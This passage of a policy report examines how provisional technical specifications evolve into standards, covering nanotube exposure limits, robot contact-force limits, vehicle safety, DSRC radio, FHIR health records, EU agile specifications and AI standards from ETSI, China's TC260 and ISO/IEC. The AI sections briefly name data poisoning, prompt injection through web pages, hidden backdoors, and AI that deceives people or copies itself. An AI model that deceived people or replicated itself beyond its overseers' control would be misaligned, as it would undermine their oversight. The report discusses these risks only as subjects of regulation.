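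NIOSH set its nanotube limit at the lowest level laboratories could reliably measure. When it wrote its 2010 draft, it already thought workers might be at risk below 1 microgram, but laboratories could not reliably measure less than 7, so it proposed 7. By 2013, better methods allowed laboratories to measure 1 microgram reliably, and NIOSH lowered the limit to match.

In the 2013 bulletin, NIOSH reviewed 54 animal studies, 44 of which found lung inflammation. Its upper-bound estimates were that 0.5% to 16% of workers exposed at the new limit of 1 microgram for a whole career would develop early, mild lung effects, though it knew of no worker who had fallen ill. NIOSH clearly did not think the limit eliminated the risk, and it explained this openly, so a careful employer could aim lower.

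By then NIOSH also wanted employers to screen nanotube workers for early signs of lung disease, as Safety+Health's *NIOSH issues recommended exposure limit for carbon nanomaterials* reported. It was similarly cautious with silver. In the first draft of its silver bulletin, in 2016, NIOSH called the data "too limited" for a limit specific to particle size, as quoted by JD Supra. In 2018 it proposed a limit of 0.9 micrograms, which it kept in the final version.

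NIOSH therefore kept its promise to update its advice. But most of the new evidence came from toxicology laboratories and would have arrived without the interim guidance, so this is a weak example of learning from use. Nanotube workers also went four years without a final limit. The harm from this delay depends on whether their employers followed the advice to control exposure, which only a survey of workplaces could establish.

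### How hard may a robot press on a person?

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences. Manufacturers now also sell lighter arms that share a space with people, and these will sometimes bump into someone or trap a hand. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gave companies force and pressure limits for such contacts, with separate limits for brief impacts and for clamping, where the person cannot move away. The force limits matter most for blunt surfaces, and the pressure limits for edges and corners.

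According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the earliest reference limits came from searches of the medical literature for injury data. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers, then paid the University of Mainz to measure the pressure at which people start to feel pain. The university tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. It measured each person at 29 points on the body in three rounds and finished in October 2014.

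The machine pressed a small, round-edged metal plunger against the body with increasing force until the person reported the first slight pain. ISO set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so the "pain threshold" in this context is a level at which about three-quarters of the volunteers had already begun to feel pain. Slight pain begins well below the force that causes serious injury.

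The study was also limited to clamping, with one plunger shape, on healthy adults. ISO took its impact limits from literature surveys, as *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* explains, and for most of the body it allowed twice the clamping value. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, say that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional because no complete set of verified limits existed when ISO published the specification.

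Behrens works at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg that DGUV funded to fill the gaps. Between 2015 and 2019 its researchers pressed a plunger against volunteers and swung a weighted pendulum into them, in steps small enough to stop at the first pain. The doubling rule turned out to be crude. The force that people tolerated in an impact was between 1.1 and 2.8 times the force they tolerated in clamping, depending on the body part. For the abdomen the researchers arrived at limits of 60 newtons for clamping and 80 for an impact, where doubling would have allowed 120. (A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple.)

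They also repeated the Mainz measurements on a control group with the same type of machine and got very different pressure limits at many points.

| Body point | Limit from Mainz (newtons per cm²) | Limit from the control group (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Palm | 260 | 70 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 |
| Bony bump at the base of the neck | 210 | 70 |
| Forehead | 130 | 110 |
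| Shin | 220 | 210 |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 240 |

If a robot traps someone's palm with an edge that touches half a square centimetre of skin, the Mainz limit allows it to push with 130 newtons, while the control group's limit allows only 35. A company whose robot pushes with 130 newtons would have to slow it down or pad the edge to meet the lower limit.

Behrens and Pliske did not believe the Mainz figures represented people's real pain thresholds, and strongly recommended their own for future standards. Both sets of figures warrant caution. The control group appears to have had only ten members. The two studies' results were also much closer for force than for pressure, although the volunteers felt the same kind of plunger. This suggests that the difference comes partly from how pressure was measured or analysed, and less from how much people can bear. However, a 2019 South Korean study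 supported the Magdeburg results.

### What the 2025 robot standards kept

In early 2025 ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into a full standard, ISO 10218-2, according to the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025). The contact limits are in an annex labelled informative, so the annex itself sets no requirements. Meeting the normative clauses can give a presumption of conformity with EU machinery law.

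ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots had already asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a gentle robot would be acceptable if it were handling a knife. A buyer who saw an arm labeled "collaborative" might overlook the danger of the tool it held.

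The Mainz study still supports at least one number in the companion standard, ISO 10218-1. That standard has a new category, Class I, for robots that are too weak and slow to do much harm. Their moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, move no faster than 250 mm per second and push with no more than 50 newtons. Manufacturers may build them with less reliable safety functions than other robots need. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, calculate that 50 newtons on the smallest test area, half a square centimetre, comes to 100 newtons per cm². This is below the Mainz limit for every part of the body.

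However, the pressure is above the control group's limit at 20 of the 29 points. Ferraro and colleagues, who work at Italy's workplace accident insurer, also noticed that the standard gives the smallest area as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another. With one square centimetre, the pressure would be 50, which is above the limit at only three points: the jaw muscle, the neck and the abdomen. So the unclear test instruction matters about as much here as the choice between the two studies.

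This case partly meets the test for learning. Researchers worked from the body map and the third-quartile rule in ISO/TS 15066, found that some of the numbers were doubtful, and reported it more than five years before the new standards came out. However, no changed clause can be traced to their measurements. Lock-in is also unproven. Companies that had already tested their robots against the old limits would have had to pay for new tests if the limits were lowered, which is a plausible reason to resist the change. But the committee could also reasonably have preferred a study of a hundred people to a control group of ten.

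### Cars that are unsafe without being broken

On a motorway, a car that brakes by itself when its camera detects an obstacle might mistake the shadow of a bridge for a lorry and stop suddenly in front of other traffic. Replacing a part wouldn't help, because the camera, computer and brakes would all have worked as their makers intended, but the function wasn't good enough for that scene.

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, so it does not cover hazards that arise without one. ISO addressed these in ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles* (2019), under the name "safety of the intended functionality". This means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system's limitations or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

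Engineers who follow the specification divide driving scenes into known and unknown ones, and into hazardous and harmless ones. They work roughly as follows:

1. They describe what the function should do and list the ways it could cause harm.
2. They look for conditions that could trigger that harm, such as a low sun or an unusual road marking.
3. They improve the function or restrict when it may operate.
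4. They test the hazardous scenes they know about.
5. They use long road tests and simulation to search for hazardous scenes they hadn't thought of.

ISO replaced the PAS with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, less than three and a half years after publishing it.

| Subject | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of automation | Mainly 1 and 2, where the driver must supervise; higher levels might need additional measures | 1 to 5, up to cars that need no driver |
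| Definitions | First version | Reworked to clarify how a hazard arises |
| After the function reaches customers | No separate clause | New clause on monitoring and resolving problems |
| Acceptable risk | The developer specifies a target | The developer specifies a criterion |

The wider scope is a large change, although ISO (2022) lists it without naming any experience that prompted it. Carmakers were developing more automated vehicles at the time, so the committee would have had a reason to extend the scope even if nobody had learned anything from the PAS. The new clause on monitoring is more promising, because companies that follow it would collect the kind of evidence that could improve the next edition. ISO has already marked the 2022 standard for revision, and has since published a separate provisional specification for machine learning in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

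ISO did not specify an acceptable level of risk in either edition. In the 2022 definitions, it gives the example of a developer who uses traffic statistics to derive a reasonable risk of "one accident per X km", without giving a value for X. A developer who chooses a value may still find it hard to show that a car meets the target. If X is 10 million, a car that only just meets the target has about a 5% chance of covering 30 million km without an accident. The developer would therefore need about 30 million accident-free kilometres to be 95% confident that the car meets the target, and might have to start again after a major software update.

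### Which parts lasted

Procedures lasted best. The steps for finding hazards in a car with no faults are recognisably the same in both editions, and most of the robot requirements carried over into a full standard. Vocabulary needed more revision than one might expect. ISO reworked its driving definitions and dropped the term "collaborative robot".

This comparison is slightly biased against numerical limits, because a document with fewer commitments has less that can go wrong. "One accident per X km" will never be out of date, but it also lets a developer choose a generous X. Ferraro and colleagues complain that the older robot standards often left companies to assess the risks without specifying what measures to take. If a standard sets a numerical force limit, a company can test its robot with a force gauge and an inspector can repeat the test. A provisional number may therefore be worth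 having even if the evidence behind it is poor.

NIOSH's published numbers were easier to correct than ISO's numbers for robots. NIOSH had said that its draft nanotube limit depended on what laboratories could measure, so better methods were clearly a reason to lower it, and NIOSH could do that on its own authority. ISO had no comparable rule for when a new pain study should replace an old one, and its members had to vote on the revised text. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of stating the reason for a limit from the effect of a simpler procedure, but a standards body can at least state its reasons without changing its voting rules.

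Some early numbers may stay in use because nobody can get better ones. The doctors who advised the Magdeburg researchers ruled out tests on the neck muscle, where a blow could disturb vital nerves and make a volunteer faint. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the limit for an impact to the neck by multiplying their results for the jaw muscle by 1.1, the ratio between the two muscles in the Mainz clamping data. A standards committee will probably never have a direct measurement to replace this estimate.

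## What changes when law relies on a provisional specification?

ISO left its robot contact limits in an informative annex, so a company with better evidence can use other limits. Companies lose that freedom when a regulator writes a specification into a binding rule. Correcting a mistake also takes longer, because the regulator has to change the law after the standards body changes the text. US regulators have dealt with this in car radios and health records. The EU is now deciding whether to give legal effect to specifications that committees write quickly.

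### A radio standard for cars

In October 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use in the United States, set aside 75 MHz of spectrum near 5.9 GHz for road safety and traffic systems. Cars would broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second, so that a driver could get a warning about a car braking hard behind a lorry.

In December 2003 the FCC required equipment in this band to follow one specification, which the US standards body ASTM had published that year. The specification adapted Wi-Fi to moving vehicles, a technology called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). The FCC wanted any two radios to be able to communicate with each other, which is a good reason to choose a single design for a safety system.

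The 2003 ASTM text covered only how radios transmit and share a channel. The IEEE published trial-use standards for the layers above, including security, in 2006 and 2007, and replaced the main parts with full standards between 2010 and 2013. The FCC had not written these documents into its rules, so the IEEE could revise them freely. In 2010 the IEEE also finished 802.11p, its own version of the radio layer, but the FCC's rules continued to cite the ASTM text.

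Carmakers were slow to adopt dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) radios. Nearly 3,000 vehicles took part in a government-funded trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2012. General Motors put DSRC in one Cadillac model in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would fit the radios from 2021, then suspended the plan a year later. In late 2016, the US road safety agency proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it never adopted the rule.

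By then 3GPP had specified a rival, C-V2X, which uses 4G radio technology to connect vehicles directly but cannot communicate with DSRC. Ford chose C-V2X in 2019, although the FCC's rules did not allow it in the band. In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, kept 30 MHz for vehicles, and decided that C-V2X would replace DSRC there. The FCC adopted the final technical rules in November 2024 and gave remaining users about two years to stop using DSRC.

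Weak demand, more than the 2003 rule, probably explains the two decades of little use. A warning works only if both cars have the radio. If 10% of cars have one, and they are spread evenly, both cars have one in only 1% of encounters. At 50%, the figure is 25%. The first buyers therefore get almost no benefit, whichever technology the law specifies. Also, no finished rival technology existed for the rule to exclude until about 2017.

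After that the rule did matter, because companies that preferred C-V2X had to wait for the FCC to change its policy. The first waivers allowing them to use it came only in 2023. Whether C-V2X was clearly better is disputed. Its supporters pointed to longer range in tests, while DSRC's supporters pointed to many years of trials. The case for lock-in is therefore incomplete, but it differs in kind from the keyboard story. The obstacle to switching was the rule itself rather than an installed base, which hardly existed because most of the DSRC equipment belonged to publicly funded pilots.

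The idle spectrum was a separate problem. The 1999 allocation kept Wi-Fi users out of most of the band for 20 years, and would have done so even if the FCC had never chosen a specification.

### Health records and the version written into law

HL7, an international standards body for health information, publishes a specification called FHIR. FHIR divides a medical record into units called resources, such as a patient, a test result or a prescription, which an app can request over the internet. HL7 issued the first three releases, in 2014, 2015 and 2017, for trial use. With Release 4, in December 2018, it declared some parts normative, including the patient and test-result resources, and promised to keep later versions compatible with them. The prescription and allergy resources remained for trial use.

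HL7 also gives each resource a maturity level from 0 to 5 before it can become normative. To reach level 2, a resource must have worked between at least three independently developed systems. For level 3, at least ten comments from implementers at three or more organisations must have led to at least one substantive change. Level 5 requires use in at least five independent production systems, in more than one country. Few standards bodies come so close to requiring lessons from use before promotion, although implementers can also comment on a resource before using it.

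The trial releases changed in ways that broke software. In the 2015 release, for example, an app asked for a prescription under the name MedicationOrder. HL7 renamed the resource MedicationRequest in 2017, so the old request failed on a newer server.

ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, sets the rules for certifying medical record software. In 2019 it proposed to require the 2015 release of the FHIR standard and asked whether it should choose a later one. Most commenters favoured Release 4, which the final rule required in 2020. Developers had until the end of 2022 to supply it to their customers. Because of the consultation, ONC did not write into law a release that was entirely for trial use, although many parts of Release 4 were still for trial use.

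ONC could not simply require "the latest version". Under US federal rules, a regulation that incorporates an outside document covers only the edition that the agency had approved, and leaves out later revisions. ONC's answer was the Standards Version Advancement Process:

1. ONC regularly asks the public which newer versions of the standards in its rules are ready for use.
2. The head of ONC approves some of them.
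3. A developer that wants to use an approved version tells its customers and its certification body in advance.
4. The developer tests the updated product in real use and reports the results.
5. Everyone else may stay on the version in the regulation.

The process lets developers improve a certified product without waiting years for a new rule. But it doesn't solve the problem in Farrell and Saloner's model, because a developer that switches alone may lose compatibility with those that don't. It has worked mainly for documents built on top of FHIR, such as US Core, a guide to using FHIR for American patient data.

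Older versions stayed in use for years. Apple launched its health records feature in 2018 using the 2015 release. Epic and Cerner, two of the largest suppliers of hospital record systems, still offered that release alongside Release 4 after the 2022 deadline, more than seven years after HL7 published it. An app that already works gains little from switching, and the supplier pays to run both versions. ONC also kept Release 4 as the base when it updated its rules in January 2024, although HL7 had published Release 5 in March 2023.

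Staying on Release 4 does not meet the test for lock-in without evidence that Release 5 would serve American users better. Many developers planned to skip Release 5 and wait for Release 6, in which HL7 intended to make much more of the text normative. The law also got competing suppliers to offer the same version at about the same time, which the voluntary releases had not achieved.

### A European specification that is "good enough"

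CEN and CENELEC are testing a new provisional document, the European Agile Specification (EAS). The fullest description comes from a critic, the German occupational safety commission KAN, in which employers, workers, governments and accident insurers agree on positions about standards. According to KAN's *Accelerated standardisation processes at CEN/CENELEC* (2026), the procedure works like this:

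1. Someone proposes a project, and the responsible committee votes within four weeks on whether to take up the topic. Drafting can start before the vote.
2. A small team within a working group writes a first draft. Nobody has to decide yet whether the result will be an EAS or a full standard.
3. Once the draft is far enough along, the working group decides whether to publish it as an EAS. It must seek consensus but need not reach it.
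4. The committee votes within four weeks. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the text. If it fails, the draft goes back to the working group with the committee's comments. There is no public enquiry.
5. The committee then revises and republishes the EAS, converts it into a full standard by the usual procedure, or withdraws it. It must review the document at least every three years.

The committee is supposed to publish a European Agile Specification (EAS) when it considers the text safe, stable and "good enough". An EAS may not contradict a European Standard, but national bodies do not have to adopt it or withdraw conflicting national standards. KAN's *Pilot phase for European Agile Specifications* says that selected committees would try the procedure until October 2026.

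Most of this resembles a faster Technical Specification. The dispute is about letting the Commission cite an EAS in the Official Journal, which would give products that follow it a presumption of conformity. The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the manufacturer, which would otherwise have to show that its product meets the law, to any authority that doubts it. If the specification misses a hazard, people who use the product may be hurt, and the manufacturer will be in a stronger legal position because it followed the specification.

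When harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, some EU laws already let the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. The Commission was also considering using documents from organisations outside the European system. CEN and CENELEC prefer the EAS to either option. It would also be quick, but the existing committees would write it, national bodies would vote on it, and the same experts could later turn it into a full standard. CEN and CENELEC want to keep their role, but they have a point that the realistic alternative to an EAS may be a common specification rather than an unfinished full standard.

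KAN replies that only full standards should carry the presumption, not an EAS or a Technical Specification. It objects that a committee could publish an EAS despite low turnout or weak support, and that short deadlines make it harder for groups such as occupational safety experts to take part. In its view, a chance to comment on the next revision "does not replace a public enquiry prior to publication".

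How much the missing enquiry matters depends on the hazard. A review after three years would probably reveal that machines fail to connect, but it could easily miss that a dust limit is too loose. An enquiry gives a toxicologist or an accident insurer outside the committee a chance to object before anyone is exposed, although it can't replace evidence.

KAN also argues that nothing needs to replace a late harmonised standard, because a manufacturer can rely on other specifications and explain in its technical documentation how the product complies. This is harder for manufacturers than KAN suggests, because under some EU product laws those that cannot follow a harmonised standard have to pay an independent assessor, which takes time and is hardest on small firms. As a compromise, a company could use an EAS as evidence in its documentation without any presumption of conformity, and authorities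 would remain free to question it. The EAS would then be tested in practice, while the manufacturer would still have to prove that its product complies.

### Common specifications and the Commission's proposal

The Commission announced its plan for the whole system on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposed law would repeal Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, lists reasons for the revision that include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

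Several parts bear on provisional documents, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026):

- Common specifications would be "a targeted fallback measure", and the proposal clarifies when the Commission may use them.
- Interim deliverables could "support conformity" while committees are still writing the full standard.
- The Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions and safeguards.
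- Other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work.

The Commission expects these measures, together with clearer deadlines, to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

The phrase "support conformity" could mean that an interim document carries a full presumption of conformity, as CEN and CENELEC want for the EAS, or that it only counts as useful evidence, which KAN could accept. A company planning a product needs to know which applies, because only the presumption shifts the burden of proof.

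The Commission has also sought wider powers over common specifications through a separate law, part of a package called Omnibus IV. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends seven regulations, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records that negotiators had a provisional agreement by late May. According to the European Parliament's summary of the file, the Commission's power to adopt common specifications lasts only until the revised standardisation law enters into force, so the temporary arrangement will last for years if the revision takes that long.

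Industry groups complained in a *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* that the Commission would create "a parallel structure" beside the existing bodies. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that the Commission might leave out international standards, which would weaken alignment with other countries, or copy their text without paying and face copyright disputes.

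By early December 2026 the main proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council, which must agree on it before it becomes law. Sweden had sent it out for national comment on 6 November, in the Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation.

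### Dated, latest and expiring references

However these disputes end, whoever drafts a law has to decide how it will refer to a specification. The table gives the main options.

| Type of reference | When a new edition appears | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | The old edition applies until the regulator amends the rule | The law requires an outdated text | The FCC's 2003 rule on DSRC |
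| Dated, with approved newer versions | Users may move once the regulator approves it | Users split between versions | ONC's process for FHIR and related standards |
| Latest version | The new edition applies at once | Duties change without a regulator's review | An undated reference inside a European Standard |
| Expiring | The old edition lapses on a set date or after a set event | No replacement is ready | ONC's 2024 rule on US Core |

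With a dated reference, people know exactly which text to follow, and the regulator has had a chance to read it. However, every correction needs a new rule, which is tolerable for a mature subject but awkward for a provisional specification.

If a law refers to the latest version of a specification, the standards body can change what the law requires without delay. That is a lot of power for a private organisation, especially if a new edition can pass by a simple majority. A new edition could also make a product non-compliant immediately, unless there is a transition period.

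Undated references can get into law indirectly. Suppose a law accepts a 2026 standard that requires testing a product by "the current edition" of another document. If that document changes in 2028, so does the test, even though neither the law nor the 2026 standard has changed. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* allows undated references only if they don't affect compliance with the law's essential requirements, or if the drafters have considered the possible effects of later changes and explained their reasoning.

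When a legal reference to a specification has an expiry date, the regulator has to look at the text again. In its 2024 rule, ONC accepted both an old and a new version of US Core but set the old one to lapse on 1 January 2026, which gave developers nearly two years to switch. Expiry can also depend on an event. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, the Commission must repeal any part of a common specification that covers the same requirements as a newly cited harmonised standard (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). This avoids a gap in the rules, but the common specification could stay in force indefinitely if no such standard is ever cited. A fixed date avoids that problem, though a regulator with no better specification ready will be under pressure to extend it.

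Neither citing the latest version nor setting an expiry date would have guaranteed a better result for vehicle radio. A rule that cited the latest edition of the ASTM specification would still not have covered C-V2X, because a different organisation wrote C-V2X. A ten-year expiry would have made the FCC reconsider DSRC in 2013, but the Ann Arbor trial was under way and no rival was ready, so the FCC would probably have renewed it. If it had renewed DSRC for five years, it would have faced the question again in 2018, just after 3GPP finished C-V2X and two years before the FCC decided to switch.

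## How have provisional specifications been used for AI so far?

Standards bodies have promoted some AI documents quickly, in one case from a Technical Specification to a full European Standard in eight months. That leaves users little time to use the first version and report its faults. By contrast, the FCC took 17 years to replace the vehicle radio specification in its rules.

The table gives dates for the main documents. The last column shows the number of months between the first version published for use and the latest step.

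| Subject | First draft | First version published for use | Latest step | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of AI (UK, then ETSI) | May 2024 | Code of practice, January 2025 | European Standard, December 2025 | 10 |
| Generative AI services (China) | October 2023 | Technical document, February 2024 | National standard, issued April 2025 and in force since November 2025 | 14 to issue, 20 to entry into force |
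| Functional safety and AI (ISO and IEC) | By June 2022 | Technical Report, January 2024 | Comments closed on a draft of the follow-up's third part, April 2026 | 27 |
| AI in road vehicles (ISO) | By October 2024 | PAS, December 2024 | Two new parts proposed, February 2026 | 14 |
| "Zero drafts" (NIST) | Outlines only | None | NIST still writing the full texts, March 2026 | – |
| Misuse of AI models (NIST) | July 2024 | None | Second draft, January 2025 | – |
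| Benchmark evaluation (NIST) | January 2026 | None | Comments closed, March 2026 | – |

### From a British code to a European Standard

AI systems have security weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker might plant false examples in the data a model learns from ("data poisoning"), or hide instructions in a web page that the model later reads. On 31 January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on such problems, which it intended to offer to ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. The first draft had 12 principles, and after a public consultation the government added a thirteenth, on disposing of data and models securely.

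ETSI turned the code into a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, within three months. In its announcement, ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles, divided into 72 smaller ones that a company could track. ETSI circulated a draft European Standard in September and adopted it on 8 December as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard also has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions.

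ETSI could have rewritten provisions while keeping the same total, but other details also suggest a light edit. A table of definitions still mentions "the voluntary Code", which refers to the British document. It also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably by mistake. The references include the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's safety framework, which OpenAI had replaced in April 2025. None of these details changes what a company has to do, but people who had worked with the text for a year or two would probably have pointed some of them out.

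SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that reviewers examined the text extensively and national standards bodies approved it by vote. Reviewers can find many faults by reading, but they are less likely to discover which provisions are impractical. A company that adopted the Technical Specification on the day it was published had less than five months to try it before the draft European Standard appeared. The company could have written a recovery plan in that time, but it might well have had no incident to test the plan on. An earlier British code, on internet-connected consumer products, spent 16 months as an ETSI Technical Specification before it became a European Standard in 2020, twice as long as the AI specification.

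So the content passed upward almost unchanged, and there is no sign that use altered it. This may do little harm, because most of the provisions describe procedures, which lasted well in other fields. For example, developers must keep an audit trail and publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities. Some provisions are also easy to check. A developer that shares parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let the recipient confirm that nobody has altered the files. Others are much vaguer, such as the requirement to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. The standard doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand or how often it may fail.

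One practical effect of promotion was that national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national one. A Technical Specification would have left them free to keep a different approach while people compared results. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether an AI system meets the provisions. If two assessors reach different conclusions about the same system, ETSI will have a good reason to rewrite the clause they disagreed on, but it is too early to know whether ETSI will do so.

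### China's test questions

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave companies a procedure for this assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for the assessment. Although it was formally only a technical document, companies that wanted approval had a strong reason to follow it.

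The main tests work as follows:

1. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy.
2. It picks at least 1,000 of them at random and checks the model's answers, both by hand and with software. At least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and tries at least 300. The model must refuse 95% or more.
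4. It writes another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, the political system, gender and health. It tries at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The fourth test is a sensible addition, because without it a company could pass the others with a model that refused nearly everything.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in April 2025. The table compares it (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) with TC260-003 and TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023).

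| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the main question bank | 2,000 | 2,000, updated monthly | 2,000, updated monthly, in every language the service supports |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals, where the model should refuse | At least 95% | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Refusals, where it should answer | At most 5% | At most 5% | At most 5% |
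| Training data free of all 31 risks | 96% by hand, 98% by software | The same | The same |
| Suspending users who enter banned content | No rule | After three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets the number |
| Building on another company's model | Only if the authorities have it on file | The same | No rule |
| Supply of chips | No rule | Assess its security and stability | No rule |
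| Long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself | No rule | Pay close attention | No rule |
| Backdoors hidden in the model | No rule | No rule | Inspect regularly |
| Models that run on the user's device | No rule | No rule | New section |

The pass rates did not change in 18 months, although the models improved enormously. The drafters did evidently reconsider how binding the rates should be. TC260-003 made them mandatory for the assessment. The draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), moved all of them to an appendix for reference. The final version moved the 90% pass rate back into the main text and left the others in the appendix with the question banks.

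The fact that the 90% threshold has lasted is weak evidence that it was well chosen, because it could last through almost any change in the technology. Each provider writes its own questions, so the same percentage can represent a hard test at one company and an easy one at another. A provider whose model improves can also replace the questions every month and stay at 90%.

The percentage also averages very different risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 harmfully and everything else safely would score 97.5% and pass easily. Separate pass rates for each risk would reveal this, but would need larger samples, since 25 questions are too few to measure a rate accurately.

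Some other clauses changed in ways that look like learning, though the timing leaves room for doubt. The October 2023 draft required that answers "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model could achieve. The version TC260 published four months later asked providers only to take technical measures to reduce errors. Because TC260 made that change before publication, it reflects comments on the draft at most. The rule on suspending users is more likely to reflect experience with the published document, because TC260-003 set exact numbers and the later national draft let each provider choose its own. However, the national draft appeared only 11 weeks after TC260-003, which left little time to learn that the numbers were wrong.

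Much more experience was available when the final version was written. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process, so the authorities had seen hundreds of assessments. Many of the companies that had to follow the rules, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also helped write the national standard. So did the phone maker Oppo and the computer maker Lenovo, which may help explain the new section on models that run on a device. Experience from use could therefore reach the drafters, and it probably influenced the text. But the published versions do not connect any change to a test result or a company's experience, so the evidence is weaker than for the email protocol SPF, where anyone can follow the path from survey to revised clause.

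The clause on long-term risks is the part of TC260-003 closest to worries about frontier AI. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. It came with no test, and neither version of the national standard kept it. TC260 took up such risks in a separate governance framework instead. Dropping the clause from a standard about testable requirements was reasonable, but it means that a service can meet every requirement in GB/T 45654 without anyone checking whether its model could help make a weapon. (A check might still happen if the provider put such questions under another heading, such as national security.)

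It is also uncertain whether companies follow the rest. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced amid "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". The national standard has been in force for only 13 months, so it is too early to look for lock-in.

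### Functional safety, from description to requirements

Functional safety means relying on a system to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand is underneath. Engineers normally specify what such a system must do and then gather evidence that it will. That is difficult with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples.

ISO and IEC first published a descriptive document, the Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), which separates three uses of AI. A neural network might itself perform the safety function, such as detecting a hand near a machine. A conventional safety system might guard a machine that AI controls, for instance by cutting the power if a robot moves too fast. Or engineers might use AI to develop a safety function that contains no AI. Because a Technical Report sets no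 requirements, a company can use TR 5469 to list the risks of a design but has less reason to report a disagreement than it would if a requirement blocked that design.

Even this purely informative document took a long time. National committees were reviewing a draft by June 2022, 18 months before publication. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Jones (2022) warned other safety engineers that anything more than editorial changes would send the text back to the earliest stage, which committees dislike. If Jones was right, the procedure discouraged large corrections just when outsiders could examine the text closely.

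TS 22440, the follow-up to TR 5469, is meant to turn that report's description into requirements. The proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems* argues that industries were already starting to use AI in safety-critical systems and that existing standards did not fully cover it. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that anyone had tried the methods in TR 5469 and found out which worked.

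In May 2024 the committee split the project into requirements, guidance and examples. BSI records no change in scope for the examples, and the abstract of the first part in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, keeps the same three uses of AI. The structure has therefore carried over intact, although the text may have changed a great deal.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who is working on TS 22440 and heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, found it interesting to standardise AI safety while "there still is debate about what AI really is". Kindermann thought that anyone using AI in a safety system today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers might one day have to justify leaving it out. Kindermann described the group's direction as bringing functional safety management to the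 AI audience, with proper control of requirements and versions and solid proof that a concept is valid. Those are established engineering practices, so TS 22440 may depend less on new discoveries about AI than its subject suggests.

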